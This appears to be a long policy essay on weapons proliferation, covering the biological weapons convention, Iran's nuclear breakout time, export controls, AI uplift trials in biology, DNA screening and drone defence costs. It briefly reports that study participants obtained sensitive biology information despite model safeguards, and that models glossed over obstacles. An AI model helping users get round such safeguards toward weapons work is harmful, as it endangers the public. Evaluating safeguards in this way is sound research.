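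The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of materials and equipment as deeply contested. Even if the session succeeds, it will not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up another working group to discuss what verification might be possible.

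CBW Events defends the convention's record, noting that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many feared. The convention probably helped by making the weapons disreputable, and its defenders can fairly say that most governments refrained from arming without needing inspectors to stop them. But a government that wants biological weapons still has little reason to expect other countries to notice in time to respond.

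### How the Iran deal bought a year

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that was designed to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials thought this would take two or three months, and the negotiators wanted to make it at least a year. Iran would have needed more time to turn the uranium into a weapon, but the negotiators counted only the production stage, which inspectors could watch, because weapon-building can take place in small buildings and is hard to observe.

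| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Length of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 allowed to enrich | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest level of enrichment | 20 per cent until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |

Iran had been running about 10,000 centrifuges, so cutting the number to 5,060 would by itself have roughly doubled the breakout time, to between four and six months. Most of the remaining gain came from the smaller stock of low-enriched uranium. Making low-enriched uranium is much of the work of making weapon-grade material, but 300 kg was too little for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mainly from natural uranium. Iran also agreed to rebuild an unfinished reactor so that the reactor could not easily supply plutonium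 for a bomb.

Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily and would probably have noticed a breakout there within days or weeks, leaving other governments most of a year to respond. The one-year figure did not cover secret plants, which were a harder problem. To address them, the deal let the IAEA monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so that Iran would have needed a hidden source for every stage. If Iran objected to an inspection at an undeclared site, the parties had up to 24 days to settle the dispute.

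Critics pointed out that the limits would expire. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years. Supporters answered that some inspections would last longer than the limits, and that a country without a deal could reach that point much sooner.

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them in stages. It enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, that April. It also stopped allowing the agreement's additional inspections in February 2021. In early 2023 an American official said Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about twelve days.

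Other governments had little trouble detecting this breakout, because Iran announced most of the steps and inspectors confirmed them, but they lacked an effective response. The United States had already imposed the sanctions it might otherwise have threatened, so its main remaining threat was force. The deal collapsed because one of its parties no longer wanted it, not because inspectors had learned too much or too little, so the trade-off between openness and security does not explain this failure either.

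### After the strikes

In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined later that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

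Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the strikes began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish how much remains or where it is. Nuclear sites were attacked again in a war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

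The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential report sent to the agency's members on 13 November. Six days later, the agency's board heard that inspectors in Iran had visited only Bushehr, an undamaged power plant, in the previous quarter.

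Iran gives security as its reason for refusing. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media, quotes Iran's ambassador to the agency as blaming the attackers for the disruption. Iran has also complained about an American offer of rewards for information on its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). These complaints may be an excuse for hiding a weapons programme, but a country threatened with more bombing would have reason to conceal its remaining sites even without one, as Saddam Hussein did.

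The strikes almost certainly lengthened the time Iran would need for a breakout at the plants other governments knew about, but they also made a new effort harder to detect. No outsider knows the real figures, but if, for illustration, breakout time rose from two weeks to twelve months while detection time rose from one week to fourteen months, Iran's rivals would have gone from having a week to respond to having no time at all. If the 60 per cent uranium survived, Iran could finish enriching it in a much smaller plant than it would need to start from scratch, and a small plant is easier to hide.

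The attackers could fairly argue that in 2025 a breakout time of two weeks was too short for anything but force. That argument is less persuasive for 2018, when the limits were still in place and other governments would have had most of a year to respond.

### A model of hiding and finding

New technology can help both the states that hide nuclear programmes and the governments and inspectors that look for them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, *Risk Analysis*, December 2025) models this contest. AI, 3D printing and simulation software may let a state build a weapon with fewer experts and smaller plants. Governments and inspectors can use satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases.

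The model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment a starting score of 20. The concealment score grows quickly at first, then levels off below 120, because even excellent software cannot remove the need for materials. The detection score rises in steps, by five points in year 3 and four in year 7, because governments have tended to improve their methods after a crisis. For example, the IAEA gained wider inspection powers after the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

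The chance of detecting a secret attempt depends on the gap between the scores:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

where the gap is the concealment score minus the detection score. If detection is five points ahead, the chance is 89 per cent. If concealment is five points ahead, it is only 21 per cent. However far concealment pulls ahead, detectors keep a 10 per cent chance.

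Allison and Herzog assume an average of one secret attempt every twenty years, with about ten countries having the necessary knowledge and each having a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in a given year. In some versions the rate can rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection. They also test a crash programme to improve detection, with larger steps of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

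The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. The doubling times measure how fast concealment tools improve before that improvement slows.

| Doubling time | Usual detection, fixed rate of attempts | Usual detection, rising rate | Crash programme, fixed rate | Crash programme, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
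| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

The formula is so steep that the results depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection. With the usual improvements in detection, that happens after about 6.3 years in the slowest case, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fastest. This is why Allison and Herzog find that bringing an improvement forward by two years can help more than doubling its size. The crash programme achieves so little in the fastest case because concealment still overtakes detection after about a year and a half.

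The crash programme's best result depends on ending the calculation at ten years. In the slowest case, detection is only about two points ahead by then, and under the same equations it loses its lead about four months later. Better detection delays the danger by about four years, which is valuable, but does not remove it.

Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast, and that caution is justified because nobody has measured either score. At the starting gap of 30 points, the formula makes detection practically certain, yet inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991. To check the rate of attempts, they count the secret programmes that other countries have discovered, which leaves out any that remain hidden.

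The fastest case also assumes that the ability to hide a nuclear programme would double as quickly as some measures of AI ability. AI may well improve that fast, but a state would still have to obtain uranium, build plants and get its engineers to work together. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because many countries will already have people who use it well, just as Ukraine already had hobby drone racers who helped start its military drone force.

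A more basic limitation is that the model counts any detection as a success, even if it comes too late for governments to respond. A programme that inspectors find a week before the first bomb is ready counts the same as one they find in its first month. If only timely detection counted, the risk could be considerably higher than the table shows. Allison and Herzog conclude that if concealment tools improve as fast as in their last case, governments would gain more from controlling those tools and reducing the demand for nuclear weapons than from spending more on detection.

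## Can the means of making a weapon be kept scarce?

A government that cannot dissuade others from wanting a weapon can still try to stop them from making it. To do this, it has to restrict an input that every maker needs, few suppliers can provide and somebody can trace. For nuclear weapons, that input is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Biological weapons have no obvious equivalent. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature, and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment, so the main obstacle has been skill.

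Nuclear and biological weapons also differ in how often their makers need a supplier. Each nuclear bomb needs its own uranium, so a state must obtain more for every weapon, which gives other governments another chance to notice. Bacteria multiply, so one sample may be enough. Controls on nuclear material therefore raise the cost of both starting a program and building each weapon, while controls on organisms raise only the cost of starting.

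### How enrichment became smaller

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share. The first large American gas diffusion plant, in Tennessee, pumped uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and its main building was about half a mile long. A gas centrifuge spins the gas instead, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many together.

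*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) traces the centrifuge's spread through some twenty countries. Kemp recalls, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), that enrichment once took nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

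A building of that size is hard to identify in satellite images. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments revealed another near Qom in 2009. Both disclosures came before the plants were producing enriched uranium, so a centrifuge plant can be found before it starts production. But the disclosures depended on informants and intelligence work, which cannot be relied on to succeed every time.

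### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment consortium. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that sold the parts. Pakistan bought many of those parts in Europe, including some too ordinary to appear on any export control list. It could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s.

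Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. It also supplied Libya with a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made components, traders in Dubai handled shipments, and businessmen in Europe, Turkey and South Africa provided other equipment. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The Libyan government renounced its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

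The network had operated for about fifteen years by then. It had also undermined supplier controls, which assumed that the countries able to sell enrichment technology would agree not to. One well-placed insider was enough to create a new supplier outside the agreement.

Yet Libya got little for its money. It had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges, but when it gave up the program it had assembled only a few and, by its own account, had enriched no uranium. It had few engineers who could have made a plant work, and the network could not supply them.

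### What the controls delayed

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought openly, the group extended the rules to dual-use goods such as certain machine tools.

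Iran began centrifuge work in about 1985 and did not enrich uranium on an industrial scale until 2007. The controls could have delayed Iran by at most those 22 years, and other things also slowed it. Iran was at war with Iraq for the first three years, often ran its programme badly, and suspended enrichment for part of the time between 2003 and 2007 under an agreement with European governments. Pakistan, which started earlier and faced looser rules, took about ten years.

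Kemp argues that controls of this kind matter much less than governments suppose. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge has not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary countries have steadily become better at engineering. Nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. According to MIT News, his historical research found that existing policies would not have stopped past cases of centrifuge development. Kemp concludes that governments may have to return to institutions that address why states want the bomb.

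Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, welcomed the article. But he observed in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American specialists had disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and that one article was unlikely to settle the question.

Defenders of export controls have long argued that nobody designed them to be a complete barrier. The controls make a programme slower and more expensive, which gives diplomacy time to work, as it did in South Korea. They also produce evidence, because a state that has to buy abroad leaves behind invoices, shipping records and middlemen who may talk. Such evidence helped intelligence agencies unravel Khan's network.

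The record of recent programmes supports both sides. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all bought from abroad, even though Kemp thinks a country can manage without imports. If states prefer imports, controls slow the route they actually take. But a government that has studied what happened to Libya might decide to make everything at home, which would leave far fewer traces. Kemp also counts only countries that went ahead with centrifuges, so the count cannot show how many others considered the difficulties and never started.

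### Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biology

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known test of whether a wealthy private group can make biological weapons. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets of hundreds of millions of dollars. The police largely left it alone for years. It began trying to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax in 1990 and released what it had made in several attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease.

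The cult had much more success with chemical weapons. Its two main attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) examined why in *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed leading members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference to tacit knowledge. At the study's launch, he said that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained with viruses and had little experience of bacteria.

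According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted after the underground attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No terrorist group has yet done so with a biological weapon. This is reassuring, but Aum is only one case, and it could have avoided some of its mistakes. The FBI eventually blamed the American anthrax letters of 2001 on an army scientist who had worked with the disease for many years and who killed himself before any trial. If the FBI was right, one skilled person managed a biological attack that Aum, despite its wealth, lacked the skill to carry out.

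### Skill in state programmes

Governments have run into the same obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's. She found that the results depended less on money, equipment and written instructions than on whether experienced people worked together for long enough under competent managers.

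Her Soviet evidence is especially useful because the programme was so large. The factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received the documents for an anthrax weapon that military scientists had already developed. Its staff still took several years to produce the weapon, and they needed help from specialists who moved there. The secrecy that hid the programme from foreign governments also slowed it down, because it kept scientists from talking to colleagues who had solved the same problem.

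In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), a post for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer organisms.

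Judging by these numbers, laboratory competence is widespread, but that doesn't mean it is enough to make a weapon. The state programmes, whose staff had far more than basic training, are evidence that it isn't. But those programmes were trying to make dependable weapons in quantity, and a terrorist might settle for less. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of attack people have in mind.

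### Can AI supply the missing skill?

If skill is the barrier, an AI model that could teach it would reduce the initial effort of developing a biological weapon for a great many people at once. Two early studies, an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, detected no significant advantage from AI over the internet alone in planning an attack, but both were written exercises that used older models (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

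The largest test in a real laboratory ran from June to August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions turned off. Over eight weeks, without a teacher, the participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use routinely.

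Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

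The result surprised specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions made in advance by 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. On average they expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, and 12 per cent of the other group. A co-author's account of the trial, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards.

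Nine successes among 153 people are too few to exclude a sizeable effect. By the trial's estimate, AI could have cut the chance of finishing the central tasks by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project, so even those who finished did not show that they could do the work alone.

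*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the central tasks, suggests that many failures reflected poor plans rather than just poor lab technique. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. But the notebooks showed that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

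The models had often given bad advice on a part of the task that needs no manual skill, and people without training could not tell. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect, but until someone runs one, this is an inference from transcripts. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year to set up, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

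AI helps far more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the full benefit of the models. Almost nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

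Ten of the 57 did all the written tests, and a few participants found some of the questions online, so the exact multiple is somewhat uncertain. The direction of the result agrees with the laboratory trial, in which people with AI got started more readily but rarely finished. It also leaves the physical barrier as the important one, and machines may lower that too. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions that an AI model had written.

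### What the developers concluded

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models could help people with no scientific background create dangerous biological agents, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July it applied its strictest biological safeguards to a new product as a precaution.

Anthropic separates two dangers. One is that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. The other is that it could replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic said it could not be sure whether its Mythos 5.1 model posed the first danger, and was applying safeguards as if it did. It concluded that the model did not pose the second. Three months earlier it had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous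 models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The evidence on experts comes mostly from small exercises. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, five teams spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

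The crop exercise suggests that AI can replace much specialist knowledge, at least on paper. In the planning exercises, however, the model's answers tended to dismiss practical obstacles until somebody objected. People with expertise caught the errors, while others carried them forward. The novices of 2025 failed in those circumstances. For now, AI seems to extend what trained people can do more reliably than it makes beginners competent.

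A company that runs a powerful model can also restrict its use, much as a uranium supplier can refuse a sale. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Such decisions are difficult because, as Anthropic notes, a skilled user can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

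Refusing service does not restrict software that people can download. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. About three in five of the advanced tools that its compilers classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The makers of one open model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training it further.

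### Screening orders for DNA

A design on a computer can't do any harm until someone makes it into a physical molecule. Most researchers buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, and Chan and colleagues regard this purchase as the natural place for a safeguard. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order the sequence.

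Screening has three main gaps. Some companies don't do it. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines, so there may be no order to screen. Most systems look for similarity to known threats, so they may miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to do the same thing in a different form. Screening also does nothing to stop an attacker who obtains an organism from nature or steals it from a laboratory.

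Partial coverage protects less than it seems to. Suppose that 95 of 100 companies screen, and that each catches nine dangerous orders in ten. A buyer who picks a company at random has about an 86 per cent chance of being caught, but one who knows which five companies do not screen has no chance of being caught. Protection against careful buyers therefore depends almost entirely on whether the last few companies screen, and those are the ones a voluntary scheme is least likely to reach.

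American DNA screening has nevertheless been largely voluntary. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding, but not private buyers, would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening that December as part of a wider law on biotechnology. In September 2026, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's article about the blocked scientists, still reported gaps in American DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. Anthropic had blocked the scientists voluntarily, and no law would have stopped them if it had not.

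### Where control has bought time

| Input | How concentrated the supply is | Civilian trade | Time that control has bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Plants in a small number of countries | Small, since most power reactors use low-enriched uranium | Decades for most countries |
| Centrifuge technology | A few firms in the 1970s, many capable countries now | Moderate, because the tools and metals have other uses | Probably years, but at most part of Iran's 22 |
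| Organisms and laboratory equipment | Very dispersed | Very large, in medicine, food and research | Little, though lack of skill has held groups back for decades |
| Synthetic DNA | Specialised companies, with desktop machines spreading | Large | Unknown |
| AI models for biology | A few companies for the strongest, anyone for open ones | Very large | Probably only until open models catch up |

Controls have worked best on products with few suppliers and few legitimate customers. When civilian trade is large, refusals hurt legitimate users and dangerous purchases are harder to pick out. Drone parts would be harder to control than anything in the table, because factories sell them by the million to hobbyists and businesses. The advanced chips that train AI models are a mixed case, because very few factories make them but their civilian market is vast.

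In biology, the longest delay came from a shortage of laboratory skill, a barrier that governments did not create and cannot easily strengthen the way they can tighten an export list. If AI or automation erodes that barrier, governments will have to control something else. Synthetic DNA is the most promising candidate because, unlike a skill or a program, it is a physical product that has to be made. Controls on it will weaken as desktop machines let more buyers make their own, so a screening law would achieve more if governments passed it while most buyers still order from companies.

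## Does defence catch up when attack becomes cheap?

Drones and malicious software became cheap to copy before governments had agreed any limit on them. When nobody can keep such weapons scarce, defenders need either a way to stop attacks that costs less than the attacks themselves, or a threat of retaliation that still deters attackers.

### How many drones, and at what price

The most common drone in the war between Russia and Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers into its target by watching its camera feed. Ukraine built 3,000 to 5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, at $300 to $400 each, according to the online journal Just Security. Larger ones, with ten-inch propellers, cost 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (roughly $240 to $830) in April 2026, according to Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026).

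| Year | All Ukrainian drones | Ukrainian FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No reliable total | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2023 | 800,000 | No reliable total |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | About 1.2 million |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | Capacity for more than 8 million |

The totals come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The FPV figure for 2024 is derived from the defence minister's statement, in Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*, that deliveries grew almost 2.5-fold the next year. The capacity figure covers more than 160 companies and comes from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). It exceeds the plan because it counts what factories could build if they had the funding. Two articles on the technology site TechRadar report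 that President Volodymyr Zelensky has spoken of 10 million drones a year, while independent analysts expected 5 or 6 million in 2026.

Ukraine's total drone output doubled about every ten months between 2023 and 2025, and the plan for 2026 implies a doubling time of about fifteen months. But armies use up small drones almost as fast as they receive them, so neither side has been able to stockpile large numbers for a surprise attack. The Warsaw think tank OSW (2025) estimated that a single brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed around 2,500.

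Russia has also expanded drone production, though it is unclear by how much. Ukraine's General Staff, quoted by RBC-Ukraine (2026), said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence assessments reported by TechRadar put Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Even for 2025, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than two, although Ukraine has spies, captured drones and a strong reason to count carefully.

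Long-range drones cost much more. Iran began supplying Russia with its Shahed-136 in 2022 and later helped it set up a factory to build them. Odessa Journal's *Production of Ukrainian FP-1 drones has caught up with Shaheds* cites a 2023 estimate of about $193,000 for a Shahed. Most later estimates for the version Russia builds itself are below $100,000. The same article reports that a Ukrainian equivalent, the FP-1, went into production in 2025 at $55,000 each and about 3,000 a month. Iran publishes no figures for its own output.

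A drone arsenal can be expensive even when individual drones are cheap. OSW reports that Ukraine set aside about $23.5 billion for domestically produced drones in 2025. Three million FPV drones at $400 each would cost $1.2 billion, about a twentieth of that.

### How they slipped past export controls

Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. Its members, now 35, promise to refuse almost all exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. They decide case by case on those that can fly as far but carry less.

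A Shahed-136 flies well over 1,000 km with a warhead of about 50 kg, so only the weaker rule covers it, and Iran never joined the regime. An FPV drone flies perhaps 20 km and falls under neither rule. The regime's founders assumed that a dangerous missile would be large, which was sensible when the danger was a nuclear warhead but did not allow for thousands of small warheads.

Controls on parts have worked little better. Investigators who took apart Iranian drones in Ukraine in 2022 found that most of the components they could trace came from American companies, which had made them for ordinary commercial products. FPV drones depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and Vector's article lists Chinese New Year, when many Chinese factories close, among a Ukrainian manufacturer's hidden costs.

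The Islamic State group was already dropping grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016. The magazine Reason calls newer drones a "poor man's air force" and describes how the Lebanese militia Hezbollah surprised the Israeli army with cheap attack drones. In October 2026 the magazine reported that militias on both sides of Yemen's civil war were using similar drones. Drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to UN figures in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

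### What it costs to stop one

Let *a* be the price of one attacking drone, *q* the share of drones that the defender stops, and *c* what the defender spends on each one it stops. Since only a fraction 1 − q arrive, the attacker pays

a / (1 − q)

for each drone that gets through. This exceeds the defender's cost per interception when

q > 1 − a/c

The table gives that break-even rate for a drone priced the same as the FP-1 and for one priced at the 2023 estimate for a Shahed. The newest Patriot missile costs about $4 million, according to American budget documents, and a common medium-range missile costs about $1 million. Ukrainian companies have sold small interceptor drones for around $2,500. The table assumes one interceptor in four succeeds.

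| Means of defence | Cost per interception | Break-even rate, $55,000 drone | Break-even rate, $193,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot missiles | $8 million | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| One Patriot missile | $4 million | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| One medium-range missile | $1 million | 94.5% | 80.7% |
| Four interceptor drones | $10,000 | Any rate | Any rate |

In 2025 Ukraine's air force usually reported stopping between 80 and 90 per cent of Russia's long-range drones, including decoys. At 85 per cent, Russia spends about $367,000 on $55,000 drones for each one that gets through. Both kinds of missile cost more than that, and interceptor drones cost far less. By Jervis's measure for arms races, the defender must spend about $73 on Patriots, or about 18 cents on interceptor drones, to offset each dollar spent on attacking drones.

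Defenders can also run out of missiles. The Ukrainian air force counted more than 6,000 long-range drones and decoys in July 2025, while Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in all of 2025. Dar (2026) notes in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics* that even failed attacks help the attacker by using up interceptors. Defenders try to save their best missiles for the most dangerous targets and use guns and cheaper missiles against the rest.

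The comparison so far leaves out the damage. If each drone that gets through destroys something worth D, the defender's average loss per attacking drone is qc + (1 − q)D. As long as an interception costs less than a drone and a hit does more damage than a drone is worth, the attacker loses more money than the defender when

q > (D − a) / (D − c)

If interceptor drones cost $10,000 per interception and attacking drones cost $55,000 each, an attack costs the attacker more than the defender once the interception rate passes 76 per cent, assuming a hit does $200,000 of damage. If a hit does $1 million of damage, the rate must pass 95 per cent. Ukraine's reported rates lie between the two. On these figures, cheap interceptors have made long-range drone attacks on houses and warehouses cost more than the losses they cause, but a power station is still a good target. The value of the target also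 explains why firing a $4 million missile at a drone can make sense. The missile costs far more than the drone, but much less than the $20 million transformer it might save.

Guns are another cheap way to destroy a drone, since a burst of shells costs at most a few thousand dollars. But a gun protects only the area within a few kilometres. A country the size of Ukraine needs many guns, with crews awake every night, so most of the expense comes from keeping them ready to fire.

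Jamming has the most favourable costs of any defence, because a jammer that breaks the radio link between pilot and drone costs the same whether ten drones come or a thousand. The cost of each interception therefore falls as attacks increase. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming a leading cause. At $400 a drone, the attacker spends $1,000 to $2,000 for each one that gets through. A tank costs several million dollars, so the attacker can afford many such hits for each tank it destroys.

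Both armies then began to fly drones that trail a long optical fibre instead of using radio, so jammers had no effect on them. Hezbollah's drones were of this type. Russia also responded to interceptor drones with jet-powered versions of the Shahed that many interceptors could not catch. But a jet engine makes the drone more expensive, so even a partly successful defence can reduce the attacker's price advantage.

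### What happened to deterrence

Cheap drones have let weaker parties attack stronger ones. The Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles in November 2023, and hit or threatened more than a hundred. American and British bombing from January 2024 did not end the campaign. The Houthis had already lived through years of Saudi air strikes, so the threat of more bombing added little to the losses they expected.

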